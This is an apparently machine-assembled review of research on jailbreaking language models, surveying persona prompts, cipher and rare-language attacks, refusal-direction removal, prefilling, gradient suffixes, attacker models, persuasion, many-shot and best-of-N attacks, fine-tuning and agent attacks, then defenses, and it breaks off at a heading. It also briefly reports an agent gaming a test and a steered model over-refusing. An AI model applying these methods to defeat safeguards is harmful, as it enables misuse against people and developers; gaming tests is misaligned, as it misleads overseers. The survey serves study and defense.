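# Jailbreaking large language models: attacks, defenses and evidence

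## What is a jailbreak, and why does safety training leave openings?

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as a harassment campaign against a named person or directions for making a weapon. The term comes from smartphones, which owners "jailbreak" to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Users of ChatGPT began trading jailbreaks within weeks of its release in November 2022, and a research field soon grew up around the practice.

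Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse. They include monitoring, limits on access, and safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that check inputs, outputs or internal activations and can block a response. Safety training is the safeguard inside the model, the part of its training that teaches it to decline harmful requests.

Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The base model will continue almost any text in the style of its sources, including harmful text. To turn it into a chat model, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers. In a further stage, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models rate its answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The model learns to refuse harmful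 requests in these later stages, from example answers that decline them or from higher scores for declining. Training also has to discourage over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests, because it would make the product useless. The model keeps what it learned about subjects like chemistry or fraud throughout this process, but training changes when it will write that information down.

### Definitions

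Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that a safety-trained model M would refuse, applies a transformation T, sends T(P) and receives the response R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true, meaning that a judge decides the response fulfills the intent of the original request. The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, compares R with P and ignores T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. For example, if the attacker disguises the request as one for a bedtime story, the attack succeeds only if the model's story contains the forbidden information.

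The formula describes attacks through the prompt. Other jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and alter M, for instance by editing its weights. Such white-box attacks need access to the weights, which anyone can get for an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, run and change. Black-box attacks need only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method against the particular defense being tested. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies differ on what counts as universal. Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's consent or in the public interest.

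The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the judge reports success. A low rate does not always mean a safe model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate review of 272 studies, found that some models have low rates because they fail to carry out the transformed request.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, email or document that overrides what the user or developer asked for. An injected instruction might, for example, make an assistant forward the user's mail to a stranger. The two kinds of attack can use similar techniques. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a prompt that tells the model to rant about OpenAI's content policies, then write a dictated line that dismisses the rant and turns to the forbidden request.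 The dictated line works like injected text, but the attack is still a jailbreak because the user supplied the line.

### The early community

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which told ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. CNBC was reporting on it by February 2023. Other prompts from those months also used role-play, such as telling the model to act as an amoral confidant or to pretend it was in a developer mode that didn't exist. The website jailbreakchat.com collected these prompts and let visitors vote on which worked best.

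*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this scene. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 jailbreaks among them. Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, nearly four in five did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. When the researchers tried the jailbreaks on questions from 13 forbidden categories, five reached an ASR of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days.

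OpenAI responded by updating ChatGPT, and about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time against the version released on November 6, 2023. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%, which suggests that the update blocked particular wordings more than the underlying technique.

Jailbreakchat.com stopped updating after May 2023, and hobbyists moved to larger prompt-sharing sites. The most prominent hobbyist since then goes by the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator and is known for publishing jailbreaks of new models soon after their release. Meanwhile, researchers began to study how people write jailbreaks and to automate the process. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) had 92 people of varied backgrounds write jailbreak prompts, then used the findings to build a prototype that generates them.

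### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Why did such crude prompts work? Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and used both to design new attacks.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text well, follow instructions and stay safe. An attacker can write a prompt for which the safe answer does badly on the other goals. Persona prompts such as DAN do this in two ways. First, the description of the character is a dense set of instructions, and the model has learned to follow instructions. Second, the prompt has the model open each reply in the character's voice, and in ordinary text a speaker who starts that way rarely stops to apologize. When Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the opening, a prompt that dictated an eager first line drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when a bare greeting replaced that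 line.

Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining text is far more varied than the examples used for safety training, so a model acquires abilities that no refusal example covers. The paper's main case is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to read and answer an encoded request, but its safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural. Attacks that use ciphers or Morse code exploit the same gap, as do attacks in rare languages. A model may learn to read a rare language from a modest amount of web text, while its safety examples include little or none of it. Hong and colleagues list rare languages among the blind spots of current defenses.

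To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data. These requests make the test hard because the developers had used such examples to inform safety training. The researchers sorted every response by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that drew an on-topic answer.

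| What the attacker sent | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt from jailbreakchat.com | 75% | 0% |
| The request in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| The best combination of simple techniques | 94% | 84% |
| Whichever of 28 attacks worked on that request | 100% | 100% |

The three strongest attacks were then tested on 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had written and which neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Claude's results are more informative because Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play prompt failed on Claude, but for every request in the main test, some other method worked. However, the labels recorded only whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate or useful.

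Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix these failures. Competing objectives come from what training optimizes. The RLHF objective for InstructGPT, GPT-4's forerunner, rewards preferred answers, but it also penalizes drift from the earlier model and includes a term for predicting pretraining text. Safety therefore trades off against other aims at any model size. Mismatched generalization may get worse with scale, because safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, and 91% of its replies to the Base64 attack were unclear, whereas GPT-4 could read it and was therefore open to the attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't block a request written in a cipher it is unable to decode.

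That is an argument against relying on scale, but it does not rule out widening safety training as fast as models' abilities grow. The models in the study are now several generations old, but researchers still start from its two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually. The hypothesis is that the combination can succeed because the resulting request falls outside what safety training covered.

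A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues more broadly that the model learned something that produces refusals on familiar inputs, but not the rule its trainers intended. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The description fits cipher attacks well but persona attacks less well, because some of the model's training also favors going along with a persona.

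### Refusal as a direction

Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of GPT-4 or Claude, so they had to infer causes from the models' behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer updates. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions (μ) and for 128 harmless ones (ν), then took the difference, r = μ − ν. They did this at every layer for each formatting token between the user's text and the model's answer, and kept the difference that best controlled refusal on a small validation set.

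They then removed the direction by replacing each activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This subtracts the component of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding r to the activations at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

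An attacker who holds the weights can make the removal permanent with a small edit. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the edit cost less than $5 of computing. It barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. People now call models altered this way "abliterated". Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, run tests on one because it keeps its instruction tuning but has lost its safeguards. The edit's effect varied with the model and with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On one benchmark, the ASR was 79% for Qwen 7B but only 23% for Llama-2 7B, which rose to 80% once the researchers removed Llama-2's system prompt.

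A prompt alone can also reduce activity along the same direction. In Qwen 1.8B, adding a machine-optimized string of text to the end of a harmful request reduced it to the level seen with harmless requests. The components that normally write to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string in one small model and presented the result as preliminary.

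Later work has confirmed the intervention but found that more than one direction controls refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats the removal and the addition on newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the expected effects. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

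Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing questions too vague to answer. The directions for these kinds differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Yet steering along any of them made the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly changed how they refused. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several non-safety categories. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also distinguishes refusals due to lack of knowledge from refusals for safety, and reports that steering is much stronger in Llama models than in Gemma models. The 2024 result therefore still holds for how refusal can be controlled,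 but it oversimplifies how models represent refusal internally.

Arditi and colleagues also left open whether their direction represents refusal, harm or danger. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced this separation through the training of the open model OLMo-3. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived later stages with one rotation. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor in the base model. Removing this direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. The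 detailed causal test covered only OLMo-3, and Llama appeared to draw on moral content more broadly when refusing.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and this text can affect whether they refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and steered the model's activations away from refusal. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when its original chain of thought was kept, 70% when the chain of thought was deleted, and 94% when it wrote a new one under steering. When the new chains of thought were reused without steering, the model still complied with 48%. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, which makes it harder to remove by tampering with activations and gives attackers a second target.

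### The first few tokens

The refusal direction concerns the moment before an answer starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined answers token by token in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found that safety training mostly changes how they begin.

Qi and colleagues first observed that refusals are stereotyped. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time. They then took the base model, which has had no safety training, and began its answers with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to as little as 2%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely, without changing anything else.

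To see whether training takes the shortcut, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the chat model and its base model at each position in a harmful answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, which makes the training fragile. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is P(h₁|x) × P(rest|x, h₁), where h₁ is the answer's first token. Training can reduce this product to zero by reducing the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at one. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the probability that the model completes the harmful answer is just the second factor, which can still be high.

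Supplying the start of the model's answer is called prefilling, and some developer interfaces have allowed it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first forty. The same weakness helps explain Wei and colleagues' result with prompts that dictate the answer's first line, and why a few steps of fine-tuning can undo safety training.

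Qi and colleagues traced the shallowness to the training data. Nobody naturally writes an example in which an assistant gives half a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad beginnings it would need to learn to recover from. They therefore wrote 256 examples of such recoveries and fine-tuned the model further on them. The attack success rate (ASR) with five prefilled tokens fell from 42% to 3%, though the training slightly reduced general quality. ASR fell proportionally less against machine-optimized suffixes, from 66% to 19% on one benchmark and from 37% to 18% on another.

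Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis and looked for the mechanism. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to a training signal that is concentrated on early tokens and weakens along the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this under certain assumptions, showing that once a harmful answer has begun, its later tokens are so predictable from the earlier ones that standard training hardly changes them.

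Shallowness also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering, which moves the main change from the opening words to the assessment. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds safety into pretraining, an approach Wei and colleagues had suggested in 2023.

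The two mechanistic accounts are hard to combine. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a single direction that separates refusing from complying after a prefill. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best direction scored 0.73 and a probe using the full activations scored 0.85, so the decision at that stage seems to be spread across more than one direction. The sample was only 70 responses, and the pattern held across Qwen models but not in a model from another family. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions more generally that such findings come from selected models and settings and do not establish that safety as a whole is a filter added to an unchanged model.

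*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) makes an important correction to the word "shallow". It inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the model's activations there. These activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless responses, and the difference grows as the response gets longer. Even well into a harmful answer, the model still has a strong internal signal that the answer is harmful, but ordinary safety training has given that signal little influence over the next word.

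## What kinds of attack are there, and what does each exploit?

An attacker's options depend first on their access to the model. White-box attackers can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the answer, or edit the model's weights. Black-box attackers can do less, although some developers let users fine-tune the model or see the probabilities of likely next tokens. Most of the published attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed need only black-box access. The table sorts the main families of attack by the access they need and the weakness they exploit.

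| Family | Access needed | Weakness exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights, though results can transfer to closed models | An answer that opens by agreeing usually continues |
| Attacker models | Inputs and outputs | Refusal depends on wording as well as content |
| Multi-turn attacks and persuasion | Inputs and outputs | Safety examples are mostly short, and models imitate human responses to social pressure |
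| Many-shot attacks | A long context window | Models continue patterns they find in the prompt |
| Repeated sampling | Many tries | Answers vary at random |
| Image and audio attacks | Image or audio input | Refusals learned on text may not carry over |
| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | A little further training can undo refusals |
| Attacks on agents | A model connected to tools | Refusals learned in chat may not carry over to actions |

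### Gradient search

Automated searches for jailbreaks were unreliable until Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The method adds a suffix s, usually a meaningless string of tokens, to a harmful request x. It searches for the suffix that minimizes

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where y is an opening line that agrees to the request. The lower L is, the more likely the model is to begin its answer with y. The attacker does not have to specify the harmful answer itself, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. Gradients, which estimate how each possible token swap would change L, narrow the search to promising swaps.

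Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open-weight models. They then took suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, a second open-weight family, and tested them on closed models with 388 new requests. At least one suffix worked on 87% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 47% with GPT-4 and 66% with Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% with Claude 2. Without a suffix, 8% or less of the requests worked. The PaLM 2 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted a success if any of eight answers complied.

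This transfer was surprising because a gradient is specific to one model's weights. The closed models had different weights and training, and some even split text into different tokens. Earlier automated searches had struggled to break even the model they were run on. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations might explain the high success rates on OpenAI's models. They also found that optimizing for too long could reduce transfer, apparently because the suffix began to fit quirks of the source models.

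### Attacker models and adaptive attacks

Language models can write attacks in ordinary prose, unlike GCG's gibberish-looking suffixes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, then revises it using the target model's reply and a judge's score. PAIR can find a jailbreak within twenty queries, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) extended the idea with TAP, which explores several revisions in parallel and discards off-topic ones before they reach the target. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on more than 80% of requests.

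Elaborate search is often unnecessary if the attacker studies the target first. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed this by adapting the attack to each model. Where an interface revealed token probabilities, the attack used them to guide a random search. Claude models did not reveal these probabilities, so the attack used prefilling or prompts that had worked on other models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ASR was 100% on every leading model tested, including GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time. Because the models had different weak points, using one fixed attack on all of them would have made some look much safer than they were.

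### Conversations and persuasion

PAIR's target has no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a multi-turn attack relies on earlier messages in the same conversation. *Crescendo* (2024), by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, starts with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden subject in small steps, each building on the model's replies, so no single message has to look alarming. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks to safety data that consists mostly of short, single exchanges, which makes the attacks a case of mismatched generalization.

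People are especially good at multi-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024), human red teams attacked defended models over several turns and succeeded on more than 70% of requests. The same defenses had held automated single-turn attacks to success rates below 10%.

Persuasion can work even in a short exchange. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles from social psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked the models for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.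 Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion.

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment, the tendency to stay consistent with something one has already agreed to, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. The details of the prompts also mattered a great deal. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one appeal to shared identity that raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

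The absolute compliance rates do not describe drug requests in general, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. The difference between the persuasion and control conditions is better evidence. That difference was smaller than in their earlier study of GPT-4o mini, where compliance rose from 33% to 72%, but the earlier study used a non-reasoning model and some of its requests were milder, asking the model to insult the user. The newer models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning but were still not immune to it.

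### Many-shot attacks

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) used this ability to get around safety training. They filled a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then added the real request at the end. A handful of examples had little effect, but hundreds could overcome refusals, and the effect grew predictably with the number of examples. The attack became practical only when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It therefore exploits a useful new ability that safety training did not yet account for.

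### Repeated sampling

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that draws a refusal once may draw an answer the next time. Suppose that each independent try succeeds with probability p. All K tries fail with probability (1−p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^K.

If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 90 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can automate the tries.

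Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made random superficial changes to a request, such as odd capitalization, before each try. They tested 159 harmful requests with up to 10,000 tries each, and checked by hand every answer that the automated judge had flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, a single try with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of requests, and 100 altered tries succeeded on 41%. Altering the request worked far better than repeating it unchanged. Yet a prompt that had succeeded once worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again, so luck also played a large part.

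They also found that the success rate followed a power law,

−log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b),

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. Once most requests have fallen, −log(ASR) is close to the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in tries divides that share by about the same factor. For text, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

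For any one request, the chance that all K tries fail is (1−p)^K, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. This shrinks exponentially as K grows, much faster than the power law seen in the average across requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to how p varies across requests. Early tries break the easy requests, so the average comes to depend on the hard ones that remain.

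A simple case shows the effect. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after K tries is

∫₀¹ (1−p)^K dp = 1/(K+1).

This is a power law for large K, even though the failure rate for each request falls exponentially. More generally, if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls in proportion to K^(−b). A smaller b means more very hard requests and slower progress for the attacker. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of tries, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

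Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes how exact the power law is. In tests of up to 10,000 tries per request on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent b drifted upward as tries increased. Biroli's statistical model, which assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a true power law needs, predicted results out to 10,000 tries when fitted on at most 100. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights, but the pattern also held for changes to the text.

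*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a sharper split between requests. Some succeeded on nearly every try, while many never succeeded in 100 tries. Its fitted curve gives some requests a p of exactly zero, and if that is right, no number of tries would bring the ASR to 100%. But 100 failures can't show that p is zero, because a request with p = 0.001 would also fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, and would probably succeed within a few thousand tries.

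### How newer models compare

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks under the same conditions on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, so the results can be compared. The table gives the ASR for six of the attacks and the average for all 13. ActorBreaker is the multi-turn attack. ReNeLLM, listed last, rewords a request and hides it inside another task, such as completing code.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini |
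|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple adaptive attack | 95% | 99% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 54% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Persuasion | 62.5% | 63.5% | 15% | 10% |
| Best-of-N | 42.5% | 38% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 70% | 69.5% | 35.5% | 53% |
| Hiding the request in another task | 83% | 86.5% | 79.5% | 68.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 59% | 62% | 23% | 17% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini resisted most attacks far better than the others, but ReNeLLM still succeeded against them on most requests. Newer models were not always safer. Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, averaged 62%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models benefited from extensive red teaming and from training to reason about safety before answering. Their checks indicated that exposure to the test questions during training could not fully explain the improvement.

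The near-zero scores probably overstate the protection. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed their method to be adjusted for each target, so another version might succeed where one failed. Best-of-N depends on the number of tries. When Xu and colleagues measured its token use with Llama 3 8B, it averaged about 29,000 tokens per request, far too few for the thousands of tries in the original experiment.

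### Images and audio

Many models also accept images and speech, which give attackers other ways to present a request. Hughes and colleagues put harmful requests into images as text, varying features such as font and color, and into audio recordings, varying features such as speed and background noise. With up to 7,200 tries, the image attack reached an ASR of 56% on GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text prompts. The audio attack reached 71% on OpenAI's speech model, the GPT-4o Realtime API. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ASR was about 10 points higher for audio than for text, so a model's results on text do not reliably indicate how it handles speech.

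*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested ten models that accept audio. As the number of tries grew, the successful recordings came from a wider range of voices and speaking styles, which suggests a broad weakness rather than one narrow trigger. In a separate attack that altered the sound signal, many successes involved little or no alteration, so speaking the request may have been enough in those cases.

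### Fine-tuning

Unlike the attacks described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A customer can do this without seeing the weights if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful training examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals somewhat, so a customer could make a model less safe by accident.

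Fine-tuning attacks exploit the shallowness of safety training. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes "jailbreak-tuning", or fine-tuning a model on harmful examples to bypass its restrictions, and applies a version of it to GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-3.5, on which the technique had already been used. A developer can screen the data that customers upload to its service, but nobody can screen what people do with downloaded weights.

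### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. A jailbroken agent can act by itself, whereas a chatbot only produces text that someone still has to act on. In *AgentHarm* (2024), Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues wrote 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and gave the agents simulated tools. They scored how much of each task an agent completed, because an agent that agrees to a task but carries it out badly does less harm.

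Several leading models carried out many of the tasks without any jailbreak. A simple prompt template adapted from chatbot attacks then raised GPT-4o's average score from about 48% to 73%. The jailbroken agents were still capable enough to complete multi-step tasks. Safety training for chat evidently did not carry over well to tasks that involve taking actions, although the tests used 2024 models and simulated tools.

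### AI systems that devise attacks

PAIR and TAP required researchers to build a system around the attacker model. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether reasoning models could jailbreak other models with much less setup. They gave each of four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal from a set of 70, then left it to hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Three models, two of which were also targets, rated every reply for harm from 0 to 5.

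The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm rating. With 36 pairings and ten turns in each conversation, every goal had hundreds of chances to succeed, much as in repeated sampling, so the results for individual models are more informative. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-rated answer from at least one target on 90% of the goals. Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its strategy or confused its role with the target's, did so on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated answer on 90% of the goals, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

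Hagendorff and colleagues call the trend "alignment regression", because better reasoning makes models better at defeating other models' safeguards. A control experiment supports part of this argument: when the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 played the attacker on a subset of goals, only four of 900 replies received the top rating. But reasoning alone is not enough, since Qwen3 failed as an attacker despite having it. Claude's resistance also shows that capable models can be hard targets. The attackers had human help, as their instructions suggested persuasive strategies, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work.

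*Claudini* (2026) automated the design of search algorithms like GCG. Its AI agents wrote and tested new ones, starting from a library of more than 30 published methods. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best new algorithm got the classifier to pass 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing one. An attacker would still have to get a harmful answer from the model behind the classifier.

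Algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best reached a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library. In one run, an agent began gaming the test after running out of real improvements, which lowered its score on the training example but did not help on new ones. The algorithms need access to the target's weights, so for now they threaten open-weight models and classifiers more directly than closed ones.

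## Which defenses hold, and could any be complete?

Developers can screen or rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model, train the model to resist jailbreaks, or use classifiers to monitor the conversation. Xu and colleagues point out that every option has drawbacks. Training-based defenses take computing power and expertise for each new model, while many run-time defenses call a model several times to answer one question.

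Developers' own tests are a poor guide to how well a defense will hold up against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's automated attacks repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the system's responses and revised the most promising attempts. The team also ran a red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defenses, the adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time. The contestants and an automated search both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

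Only two of the 12 tests concerned jailbreaks; the other ten were of prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how little computing power that would take.

### Screening and rewriting prompts

The first defenses targeted the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds very hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

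exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

which is low for ordinary prose and very high for most GCG suffixes. Paraphrasing has a second model reword the prompt, which destroys the exact sequence of tokens the suffix depends on. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses.

All three defenses rely on the attack being fragile. A jailbreak in fluent prose, like those PAIR generates, has low perplexity and usually survives rewording. Random changes can even help the attacker, since best-of-N uses them to find a version that works. For every user, paraphrasing adds a model call and may lose details that matter, for instance in computer code, and SmoothLLM needs a separate response for each copy of the prompt.

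Another approach adds protective instructions to the prompt. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) searches for the wording that best prevents harmful answers to a collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and reached an attack success rate of 98% with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning and 96% with a gradient method. The same kinds of attack worked as on models without the defense.

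### Training the model to resist

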